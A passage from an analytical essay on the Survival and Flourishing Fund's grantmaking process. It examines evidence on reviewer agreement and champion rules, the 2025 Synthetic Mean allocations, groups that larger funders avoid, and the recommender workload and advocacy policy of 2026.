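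Individual reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Most of it was specific to the application or had no identifiable source. This is a difficulty for the S-Process, because the funder can't use trust in a recommender to identify the applications on which that recommender knows something the others don't.

The reliability of an average depends on the number of reviewers, k, and the reliability of one reviewer, r:

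reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, one of the earlier cases that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.26. Averaging three such scores raises reliability to 0.51, and averaging twelve raises it to 0.81. If SFF's twelve recommenders in 2026 each evaluated only the required 50 of about 200 proposals, each proposal got about three evaluations on average. SFF's averaged scores would therefore still have contained a lot of noise, assuming its recommenders were about as reliable as the Austrian reviewers.

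Panels seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap arises because the range of scores that counted as unfundable was over three times as wide as the fundable range.

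*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But a reanalysis found that the scores predicted results only among the top 2%, and had almost no predictive value between the top 2% and the top 20%. NIH usually sets its funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%, so the scores are a poor guide to which proposals near the cutoff will produce better results.

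SFF funded most of the proposals its recommenders saw in 2025, so deciding whether to fund an applicant may be easier for SFF than for NIH. But recommenders still have to distinguish among good applicants to decide who gets $100,000 and who gets $1 million.

Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily make their judgments more reliable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels had reached different conclusions. An SFF recommender whose colleagues come to share her view should therefore become only a little more confident in it, since another twelve people might have come to the opposite view.

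### One official's choice at ARPA-E

Low agreement among evaluators is a good argument for averaging their opinions if they disagree mostly because of error. Suppose each of twelve evaluators sees a project's true value plus an independent error of typical size 1. The average of the twelve has an error of about 0.29, but the highest of the twelve opinions is on average 1.6 too high. But if evaluators disagree because they know different things, averaging can override the one evaluator who has noticed something important. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from agreement figures, so they have to look at what happens to projects that an average would have rejected.

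*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how ARPA-E selects projects. The agency hires technical experts as program directors for three years at a time. Each director designs a program around a technical target and chooses among the proposals for it, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Outside reviewers score every proposal first, so Goldstein and Kearney could work out which ones a conventional panel would have funded.

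Goldstein and Kearney had scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors selected 31%. For each program, they compared the projects the director picked with the same number of proposals that had the highest average scores. They repeated this with each proposal's lowest score and then its highest. Among 165 finished projects, 55% would not have been selected by average score, 52% by lowest score and 47% by highest score. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figures would have been closer to 69%.

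The directors paid some attention to the reviewers but often overruled them. A proposal's chance of selection rose by about 19 percentage points for each extra point in its average score. Directors also preferred proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even when another reviewer rated them low. Between two proposals with the same average score in the same program, they were more likely to choose the one that reviewers called "creative." These are correlations, so the directors may have shared the enthusiastic reviewers' preferences without being influenced by them.

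The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. This is encouraging for champion rules, but the estimates are imprecise. For example, projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely, so the true disadvantage could be fairly large.

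Two of the 15 main comparisons favored the reviewers. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to show any of the three signs of progress. The reviewers who gave those low scores may have noticed real problems, but one or two such results out of 15 could easily be due to chance.

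The bigger gap in the evidence is that Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. They found that the directors' unusual choices performed about as well as their conventional ones, but this doesn't show that a portfolio chosen by the directors beats one chosen by a panel, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have performed.

### Champions in venture capital

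Many venture capital firms use a champion rule for early-stage investments, meaning that one enthusiastic partner is enough to approve a deal. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, found this in a survey of major US firms. The same firms usually want a majority for later-stage investments. They say they use the champion rule for early-stage deals to avoid missing outliers.

Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain this. In it, each partner learns about a different aspect of a startup, and the most successful startups are outstanding in some ways and flawed in others. If a few startups are worth vastly more than the rest, investing because of one very good sign can be better than rejecting every startup with a visible flaw. The survey shows that experienced investors believe something like this, but it doesn't show that they are right.

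Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, came closer to a test. They obtained the internal records of a startup accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and training, for ten intakes between 2017 and 2019. The accelerator's operator ranked applicants by their average score after a second interview. Fitzgerald and Ray also ranked them by the highest score any judge gave, to represent a champion rule. They then followed the 48 companies that only the average would have chosen and the 63 that only a champion would have chosen.

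The 48 companies were less likely to go out of business and tended to raise money more often. But the 63 seem to have included more that later became extremely valuable, as the investors in the survey would have predicted.

This comparison has a serious problem because the accelerator used the average to choose companies. The 48 it chose got money and 12 weeks of training, and it rejected the other 63. A company that has just received $150,000 or more should be less likely to fail, whether or not the judges chose well, so the advantage of the consensus choices may be partly an effect of the investment. The champions' result is more impressive because their outliers succeeded without the accelerator's help, but it depends on a small number of companies.

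Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges who shared a gender, ethnicity or university with a founder scored that founder 8–11% higher when they worked alone, and that these scores predicted success less well. The effect disappeared after judges had interviewed the founders and discussed them together. Companies chosen using the later scores also did better than those chosen using the solo scores, although the accelerator had again funded only one of the two groups.

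This looks inconsistent with the NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within each panel but did not make different panels more consistent with each other. However, the accelerator's judges also interviewed the founders, which gave them new information, while NIH reviewers mostly exchanged opinions about documents they already had. This suggests that SFF recommenders might gain more from questioning an applicant together than from debating the application among themselves.

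### What carries over to AI safety grants

The findings on agreement probably carry over best, because measuring agreement doesn't require anyone to know how a grant turned out. SFF could easily repeat the test by giving the same twenty applications to two groups of recommenders and comparing the resulting grants. If the groups disagreed completely, applicants would have reason to give a rejection less weight.

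The case for champions is weaker outside venture capital. An investor finds out within a decade or so which startups became valuable and can stop listening to partners whose favorites all failed, but an AI safety funder may never learn whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Follow-on funding is a reasonable sign of success for a startup. It is weaker evidence for an AI safety grant, because the next donor may know the same people and have heard the same opinions.

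A few AI safety projects plausibly matter far more than the rest, as in the model. But an investor can lose no more than the investment, while a funder's grant can do harm beyond the loss of the money.

The venture capital firms also change their rule as a company matures, while SFF uses the same rule for a new group asking for $30,000 and an established one asking for $1.5 million. A funder who agreed with the investors' reasoning might let one recommender approve an organization's first grant but want wider support for a later grant several times as large. The drawback is that an unconventional group could start up and then find no funding for its second year.

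The ARPA-E evidence also comes from narrower decisions than SFF's. Goldstein and Kearney left out the agency's open programs, in which proposals covered many technologies and several directors shared the decision. A director who chooses among battery designs can use the same expertise on all of them. An SFF recommender may have to compare a pandemic lab with a campaign for AI legislation, and her enthusiasm could be well informed for only one of them.

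### The Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2025

SFF has produced some evidence of its own. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which follows the average of the human recommenders' curves, directed $3.58 million, about 10% of the round and 40% more than the average human recommender. The table shows some of the clearest contrasts from SFF's published list, in thousands of dollars.

| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
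|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |

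The Synthetic Mean gave 42% of its money to FAR AI, GovAI and Tarbell. It gave nothing to four organizations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of the eight recommended for more than $1 million. It also gave nothing to any organization that all three human tracks had passed over.

Its choices followed breadth of support fairly closely:

| Human tracks that gave money | Organizations | Number that also got money from the Synthetic Mean | Amount from the Synthetic Mean |
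|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33 | 3 | $240,000 |
| Two | 46 | 22 | $1,986,000 |
| Three | 9 | 6 | $1,355,000 |

This is roughly what averaging should do. FAR AI may have been many people's third or fourth choice, so no individual gave it much but the average put it near the top. PIBBSS seems to have had strong support from a few people. If so, the champion rule changed funding for some well-known AI safety groups by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

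A project could get zero from the Synthetic Mean even if the average recommender liked it, because another track had already funded it. Suppose the averaged curve valued the next dollar to PIBBSS at 8 − 0.01x points, where x is the amount already received in thousands of dollars, and the Synthetic Mean's last dollar went to something worth 4 points. The Synthetic Mean would have given PIBBSS $400,000 on its own, but nothing if enthusiasts on the Freedom Track had already given that much.

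The order of turns therefore matters, but SFF didn't explain in its 2025 announcement when the Synthetic Mean allocated its money. If it took small turns alongside the humans, it had a fair chance to fund PIBBSS early on. If it spent its money at the end, it was choosing among projects the humans had left underfunded, and the FAR AI grant would be much weaker evidence of which projects it favors.

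The equal weights gave the three people on the Fairness Track a quarter of the total weight in the Synthetic Mean, though they directed only 6% of the humans' money. GovAI and FAR AI were the Fairness Track's two favorites among the organizations in the first table. The Synthetic Mean may also have favored them partly because of this extra weight, rather than because of averaging itself.

Both organizations had also asked for Matching Pledges at 0.25x, the lowest ratio any applicant chose. FAR AI would have to raise about $2.9 million from other donors to collect its full $719,000 pledge. SFF's algorithm gives the biggest boost to low ratios, so this probably raised the grants. However, the Effective Institutions Project chose the same ratio and got nothing from the Synthetic Mean.

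SFF also doesn't say how it averages the curves when some recommenders haven't evaluated an applicant. If a missing curve counts as zero, the average favors well-known organizations that every recommender evaluates. Separately, a human recommender who expected the Synthetic Mean to fund FAR AI had a reason to spend her own share on other applicants.

SFF could settle much of this without running another round. Its software already simulates how the grants would change if the funder trusted different people. SFF could give the Synthetic Mean the whole 2025 budget, weight the recommenders as Tallinn did, and publish the resulting list of grants. Comparing that list with the real one would show what the champion rule changed, though not whether the changes were good.

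### Checking how past grants turned out

Somebody would have to evaluate the organizations some years later to find out whether the selected projects were good. SFF's round announcements give the amount and purpose of each recommendation, but an evaluator would also need the recommenders' curves to distinguish projects that one person championed from those that the average favored. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' private information, so a few of them could do this without waiting for SFF.

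The evaluator should include applicants that SFF turned down. Fitzgerald and Ray could follow rejected startups, and many rejected AI safety groups presumably carry on with other donors' money. It would also help to hide each grant's size and supporters from whoever judges the results, since people tend to justify large grants from respected colleagues.

Even a careful evaluation might not settle the argument. If 45% of the grants favored by averaging were clearly worthwhile, compared with 30% of those favored by champions, an evaluator would need about 160 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SFF recommended only 88 grants in 2025. If most of the value comes from one grant in fifty, a round of that size would contain about two such grants, and the comparison would depend on which recommender happened to find them.

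A more modest check is whether the champions' predictions come true. A recommender who gives $1 million to a group that her colleagues doubt could write down what she expects it to have done in two years and what would convince her that she was wrong. This adopts the most useful part of theory-of-impact review without giving her colleagues a vote. It would take perhaps an hour for each large grant, and would give Tallinn better evidence than her reputation when he next decides how much money she should direct.

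## Organizations that larger funders avoid

A recommender who learns that Good Ventures won't fund an applicant needs to know why before she can draw a sensible curve. Suppose half of 100 applicants are good, and a large funder evaluates all of them and funds 40 of the good ones and 10 of the others. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are good, so a second donor who picks one at random has a one in five chance of choosing a good one. But if, for reasons unrelated to quality, the large funder refused to consider any of the 100, half are still good.

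In the first case the second donor faces adverse selection, which *SFF is very suboptimal* lists among the problems that SFF may not be set up to handle. SFF asks applicants which funders have turned them down and why, but many can only guess why, and those who know have good reason to give the most flattering explanation.

### Why Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. It didn't name them. It also adopted a default of not expanding into new causes. It said that it had taken on too much, and that its leaders wanted to focus on work they felt more committed to and had time to engage with. It apologized to the grantees and said the decision was not a judgment of the value of their work.

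Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures would stop funding some fields. He said it wouldn't support research on whether digital minds matter morally, for example, which his staff had wanted to explore. He also said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited attention. A borderline project could therefore be turned down even in a field that Good Ventures still funded.

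Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't see the value of the work or found it strange in ways that might harm them, for example by damaging their public reputation. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of the work was valuable in expectation. He first called the point about reputation and strangeness basically right, but later took this back because he felt readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with.

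Moskovitz also said that he spent some energy on nearly every cause, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He would rather leave insect welfare to a donor who felt strongly about it, partly because, after thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that money for insects did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. By contrast, he put up with anxiety about retribution for his national political work because he believed in that work.

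He also cared about responsibility and no longer wanted to find that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He blamed this partly on the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to reason better, and especially on its habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He thought this made room for people he didn't want to support. He couldn't get to know every grantee, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default, so he preferred to miss some valuable grants.

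I think Moskovitz cared about both his reputation and what his money supported. His remark about paying for the platform would apply even if nobody else ever found out. He had once proposed paying an independent group to make the stranger grants, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He gave the example of San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney, when he had only made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin some years later. Both concerns also help explain the shortage of time, because a grant he didn't believe in took more of his energy to defend.

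Habryka gave a harsher account in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode pretty one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest. If Habryka is right, some groups lost funding because nobody could make their case to Moskovitz, and a recommender shouldn't hold the loss against them.

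### Which exclusions are on record

The lack of a grant is poor evidence that a funder avoids an organization. The organization may not have applied, or may already have had enough money. Some organizations also turn away from particular funders. Todd said in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that many think tanks outside the US don't want to appear influenced by an American organization.

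Lightcone is the clearest documented case. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) describes grants of $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* records an earlier $4.5 million, also over two years.

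The first cut came the year before Good Ventures' announcement, and Habryka blamed it on Open Philanthropy's staff. By his account, they told him after six months of delays that they would fund only LessWrong, without having asked what the rest would cost. He had hoped they would pay for developing and running Lightspeed Grants, and he got the strong sense that they thought his work on SFF and Lightspeed was a waste of time and money. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for tools that helped him give money away, and Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's position wasn't crazy. In 2024 he said the new limits apparently ruled out any grants to Lightcone. He called them a blacklist of methods and associations rather than a shorter list of priorities. Moskovitz didn't accept the word "blacklist" but said he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't judge every grantee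 himself.

The evidence on conservative policy groups is vaguer. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy staff member confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and he rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of center. The same discussion included the argument that people need to know when the largest funder won't fund a field, because it may affect whether they work in it or earn money to donate to it.

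Todd, who had just been a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, listed categories of work that he said Good Ventures had stopped funding. They included many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and the rationality community, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said the categories were his own, not Good Ventures'. Todd is well informed, but he doesn't speak for Good Ventures or the organizations he named.

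| Organization or field | Who says a larger funder turned it away | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone's work apart from LessWrong (2023) | Open Philanthropy and Habryka | Habryka thought the staff saw little value in some of it |
| Lightcone as a whole (2024) | Habryka | Moskovitz didn't want to be responsible for the rationality community |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | A member of Open Philanthropy's staff | Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder |
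| Foundation for American Innovation and MIRI | Todd | None specific to either organization |

None of these people mentions the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and promotes stricter rules for it, or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. A cautious donor might well avoid both groups, but that is a guess, so they are not on the list.

The list also goes out of date. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. He didn't mention the rationality community. Two months later Lightcone Infrastructure was still telling donors that most large funders couldn't support it.

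### SFF's grants to Lightcone

SFF has backed LessWrong since its first rounds in 2019, but its grants to Lightcone didn't immediately make up for the money Open Philanthropy withdrew. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants averaged $1.48 million a year. In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $410,000 for Lightcone, including an earlier Speculation Grant of $250,000. For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) gives $513,500, but the figure is somewhat uncertain because the site's automatic check against SFF's list matched the amount but not the recipient. In 2025 the recommendation rose to $1.311 million, including a Matching Pledge of $500,000.

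In 2025 Lightcone spent about $3.6 million on Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, and earned $3.2 million from clients there. Its other projects, including LessWrong, used about $1.7 million in donations. It also had to pay $1 million in mortgage interest deferred from 2024. Altogether it needed $3.1 million from donors and raised almost exactly that.

SFF's 2025 recommendation was 42% of this amount, or 26% without the pledge, and some of the money may not have arrived until 2026. SFF therefore didn't sustain Lightcone alone, but losing SFF's money could still have led it to close. Lightcone expected to need about $2 million for 2026 and said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it had raised exactly $2 million, including $811,000 from SFF, losing SFF's money would have left it with $1.189 million, which is below that threshold.

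Adding up SFF's list by host charity instead of by recipient would overstate these grants. In 2025 SFF also recommended $1.197 million for four other recipients that use Lightcone as their host charity, including the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Lightcone received that money on their behalf, so it did not help close the gap in Lightcone's own budget.

Lightcone told donors that former funders had left because of political or institutional constraints, not doubts about its cost-effectiveness. This fits what Moskovitz said about his own reasons, but it fits less well with Habryka's earlier account of the staff who thought some of his projects were a waste of money. Lightcone was also likely to choose the kinder explanation in a fundraising appeal. SFF's recommenders and Speculators would already have known Habryka's work well, because he helped develop the S-Process.

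### Other groups on SFF's lists

The table compares two rounds, in thousands of dollars. The 2023 figures cover half a year and the 2025 figures cover a full year, so part of the increase is to be expected. Most of the money from Lightspeed Grants also came from Tallinn.

| Organization | SFF's recommenders, second half of 2023 | Lightspeed, second half of 2023 | SFF total, 2025 | Matching Pledge in the 2025 total |
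|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 410 | 0 | 1,311 | 500 |
| MIRI | not listed | not listed | 1,607 | 1,392 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 189 | 0 | 777 | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute | not listed | not listed | 1,635 | 0 |
| PauseAI | 0 | 20 | not listed | – |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | 186 | 0 | 1,014 | 994 |
| James Payor | 0 | 266 | 202 | 0 |

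MIRI's $1.607 million was much less certain than Lightcone's grant, although it looks larger. It consisted only of a $215,000 Speculation Grant and the $1.392 million pledge. At a 1x match, MIRI would have to raise another $1.392 million to collect the whole pledge. SFF hopes that pledges will make recipients less dependent on one source. The recipients that most need other donors may also find it hardest to raise matching money, because they have already lost the field's largest donor. MIRI has been known for far longer than most AI safety groups, so it probably has a better chance of raising the money than a new organization.

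The Foundation for American Innovation had broader support. SFF recommended $777,000 for it in 2025, about four times the amount in the second half of 2023. This included $402,000 from the Main Track and $355,000 from the Freedom Track, and none of it was a pledge. SFF's support may have been particularly useful because the foundation presumably has access to Republican officials that most AI safety groups lack, and that connection may also have put Good Ventures off.

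The AI Policy Institute received the second-largest recommendation of 2025, after the AI Futures Project, with $958,000 from the Main Track and $584,000 from the Freedom Track, again without a pledge. PauseAI has received far less. Its $20,000 in 2023 came through Lightspeed, which also recommended $30,000 and $88,900 for two other projects seeking a moratorium on advanced AI. The three grants totaled $138,900, or about 1.4% of Lightspeed's money in that round. SFF's own recommenders gave the three projects nothing, but they could already see Lightspeed's amounts, so they may have thought the projects had enough.

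SFF has also supported a lot of small-scale theory, much of it in "agent foundations", the attempt to describe mathematically how goal-directed systems reason. In the second half of 2023, this money came largely through Lightspeed, which recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, $266,000 for Payor and $100,400 for another agent foundations project. By 2025 SFF's recommenders were supporting more of this work themselves. They recommended about $1.8 million that year for eight small theoretical projects, two from the Agent Foundations Field Network and one each from Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, the Eisenstat Research Program, Live Theory and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

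Most of these projects did not depend on a single enthusiast. They received $703,000 from the Main Track and $750,000 from the Freedom Track. Seven of the eight also received money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, compared with 31 of the 88 recommendations in the round. Averaging the recommenders' curves would therefore have left many of them with some money. The exception among the better-known theory groups was PIBBSS, which received almost all of its money from the Freedom Track.

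### Does SFF mainly fund what others avoid?

Some of SFF's grants clearly go to groups that larger funders have dropped, but they are a fairly small part of its giving. Lightcone is the only organization in the table that has itself reported being excluded, and it received 4% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025. Adding MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation, which Todd says were also excluded, brings the share to 11%.

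A generous count would also include the seven policy research groups outside the US on the 2025 list, since some such groups avoid American money. The seven are the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Simon Institute, the ILINA Program, SaferAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Including them raises the share to 21%, though some of them may be willing to accept Good Ventures' money.

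SFF also funded organizations that few people would call neglected. In 2025 it recommended $1.022 million for a center at RAND, a large research institute that has worked for the US government since the 1940s, and $548,000 for Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), whose tests of AI models are known throughout the field. Almost half of the RAND recommendation was a Speculation Grant. METR got a $120,000 Speculation Grant and had to raise outside donations to receive the other $428,000.

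These grants can still be good. A famous institute may have plenty of money for government contracts and almost none for its one AI risk team, so a recommender should judge what the next dollar would do for that team and ask who else would fund it. The 2026 critic thought recommenders neglect this second question. If so, SFF sometimes pays for work that another donor would have covered.

Todd's estimates suggest that SFF didn't close the gap in 2024 either. He guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures had dropped, or didn't fully fund, had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in SFF's 2024 round. How much this could cost an applicant can be illustrated with two equally good organizations whose first dollar is worth 10 points and whose curves fall in a straight line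 to zero at $1 million.

| Bar the next dollar must clear | Total funding the organization reaches | First-dollar value below which a group gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $800,000 | 2 points |
| 3 points (1.5 times higher) | $700,000 | 3 points |
| 6 points (3 times higher) | $400,000 | 6 points |

On these curves, the avoided organization loses between an eighth and a half of its funding. The effect is harsher on weaker but still worthwhile groups. If a group's first dollar is worth 5 points and its curve also reaches zero at $1 million, it gets $600,000 at the lowest bar and nothing at the highest. Todd estimated his range from one round and didn't claim much precision, but it would leave SFF plenty of room to shift money toward avoided groups without lowering its standards.

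One argument against funding these groups is that having many funders makes it harder to withhold money from projects that could embarrass everyone, as one participant in *An update from Good Ventures* pointed out. Journalists still described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue, regardless of who paid for it. If SFF funds a group that Good Ventures dropped, and the group then causes a scandal, Good Ventures may suffer anyway. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, here among donors. I don't find it a strong reason to leave Lightcone or a conservative think tank unfunded, because most of the harm is embarrassment. It is a better reason to find out what worried the other donor. An SFF recommender could make a bad mistake by assuming that Good Ventures dropped a group for fear of bad publicity when the real reason was misconduct.

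### Depending on Tallinn instead

Berger warned in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. A group that lost Good Ventures' funding and turned to SFF in 2024 or 2025 still relied on one person, Tallinn, for much of its money. An applicant can approach 40 Speculators and twelve recommenders, which protects it against one person's bad opinion, but if Tallinn lost interest in the whole field, the applicant would have no alternative within SFF.

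Moskovitz's history suggests how this could happen. He said he deferred to his advisers for a long time, until it became too much, and then withdrew from several areas at once. He also said his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, not from formal control. Tallinn has more formal power over SFF's grants, but his departure would be so damaging because of the lack of alternatives.

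Habryka thought that dropping unusual work would make this dependence worse. He argued that such work had originally attracted Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and that future donors might never take an interest without it. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive. In his experience the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders, and he believed a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Neither had a good way to settle the disagreement, and each could be right about the donors he knew, since presumably some like strange ideas and others don't.

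Changing the recommenders each year adds another risk. MIRI got 97% of its 2025 recommendation from the Freedom Track. If that track's total had been the same as in 2024, and every grant had been cut in proportion, MIRI's funding from it would have fallen from $1.561 million to about $367,000. The recommenders might have protected MIRI by cutting lower priorities first, but MIRI couldn't have known that. Lightcone instead got 95% of its money from the Main Track, where membership seems to change more.

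Grants also vary a lot for organizations that nobody says Good Ventures has dropped. The Centre for the Governance of AI went from $5,000 in the second half of 2023 to $756,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the Center for AI Safety fell from $893,000 to $289,000, and Timaeus, a small research group, fell from $426,000 to $276,000. Some of these changes surely reflect what other donors had given. But the 2026 critic said that almost no applicant can predict its grant, and that even recommenders have little idea of the amounts until the budgets are settled at the end. He thought this was partly unavoidable because the process leaves so much of the decision to the funder.

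An organization with a steady grant from Good Ventures can treat SFF's money as a bonus and decide how to use it when it arrives. Lightcone can't do that, and neither can a theorist who lives on one grant. For such groups, I think a smaller amount promised for two years would often be worth more than a larger amount that may not come again. A recommender who agrees has no obvious way to show this on a curve that covers only this year's dollars.

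In 2026 Moskovitz seems to have supplied nearly half of the Main Round's money, so SFF depended much less on Tallinn than before. This is surprising, because Moskovitz had rejected giving through an intermediary two years earlier. The S-Process may suit him better than the arrangement he considered then, because he keeps the final decision on each grant and can refuse any he doesn't want to be responsible for.

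Moskovitz's power to decline grants also limits how much his arrival helps the groups he dropped. If he won't pay for them, they still have only one of the round's two donors. In the 2026 list, he and Tallinn both gave to The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0, a project about a group with a controversial history in the same circles, which is slight evidence that he isn't applying his old limits strictly. Tallinn seems to have been the only funder of the grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, but this doesn't show that Moskovitz refused to support it. He may have given his money to recommenders who had never looked at the application, or the process may have assigned the cost to Tallinn.

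### The 2026 limit on advocacy

According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, SFF itself introduced eligibility policies in 2026 that were intended to keep a large fraction of the money from going to "advocacy" projects. The critic said these policies wasted time recommenders had spent on evaluation, left various groups unsure of their status and could make SFF miss some good grants.

Another recommender from the round, who endorsed his post, was holding off on writing about their own greatest concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it finalized a policy in September. The recommender didn't say what the policy was about, but it was probably advocacy. Survival and Flourishing Corp's reply corrected several of the critic's claims about the software and the workload but didn't mention advocacy.

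Advocacy is hard to define. A campaign that asks the public to demand a pause clearly counts. The AI Policy Institute's polls are research, but it uses them to argue for stricter rules. MIRI published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is itself an argument. Lightcone built the website for that book and another for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should reform itself. A strict definition could exclude several of the groups that come to SFF because larger funders avoid them, while a loose one would exclude only applicants who openly call their work advocacy.

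A limit on a whole category also fits awkwardly with the S-Process, because no step in the calculation checks how much the recommenders have spent on advocacy in total. If six of them each back a different campaign with a modest amount, the total can go well over the limit. SFF could exclude applicants at the start, but then someone other than the recommenders would decide who counts as an advocate. It could trim the grants at the end, after everyone has done the work. Or it could give advocacy its own track and budget, so that campaigns compete with one another. The last option seems the fairest to me, since applicants would know the limit before they applied.

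It is unclear what SFF decided in September, and the larger size of the 2026 round makes the decision hard to infer from grant amounts. In 2025 SFF recommended $3.31 million, just under 10% of the round, for four organizations that do a lot of advocacy: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. If SFF had limited such groups to 6% of the 2026 total, they could still have received $3.8 million. An advocacy group whose grant grew in 2026 may therefore have received less than it would have without a limit.

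## Running costs, delays and the 2026 redesign

The advocacy rules were one of several demands on SFF recommenders' time in 2026. SFF had told them to expect about 30 hours of work. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a critic whom a colleague from the round calls Zach, says the compulsory tasks alone took much longer, and doing them well took longer still.

He still expected the grants to be moderately good, probably achieving over half the value that a better system could get from the same money. He made this forecast before the funders had decided anything. If the true figure were 70%, a $63.64 million round would lose the value of about $19 million in well-chosen grants.

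Asking the recommenders for more time would be a small burden by comparison. Doubling the time each of the twelve spends, from 30 to 60 hours, would add 360 hours in total. If that made the grants 1% better, the gain would be worth about $636,000, or nearly $1,800 per extra hour. SFF could reasonably ask for much more time, as long as it said so in advance and didn't waste it.

### Thirty hours for 200 proposals

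Zach's clearest example of an unrealistic task is the first skim. SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at the top of every application and scoring their interest from 0 to 4. With 200 applications, that allows 18 seconds for each. At a more realistic three minutes each, the skim takes ten hours. That leaves 20 hours to form the 50 required opinions, or 24 minutes each, before subtracting any time for meetings.

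The applications were so long that Zach doesn't think he read any of them in full, and he says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also thought that people who put in more time tended to get more money to direct, so anyone who cared about the results had a reason to keep working past 30 hours.

SFC answered many of his complaints:

| Zach's complaint | SFC's reply |
|---|---|
| The required work took far more than 30 hours | Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. The other requirements hadn't changed |
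| A bug at first made it impossible to finish the skim | The bug SFC knew of affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it |
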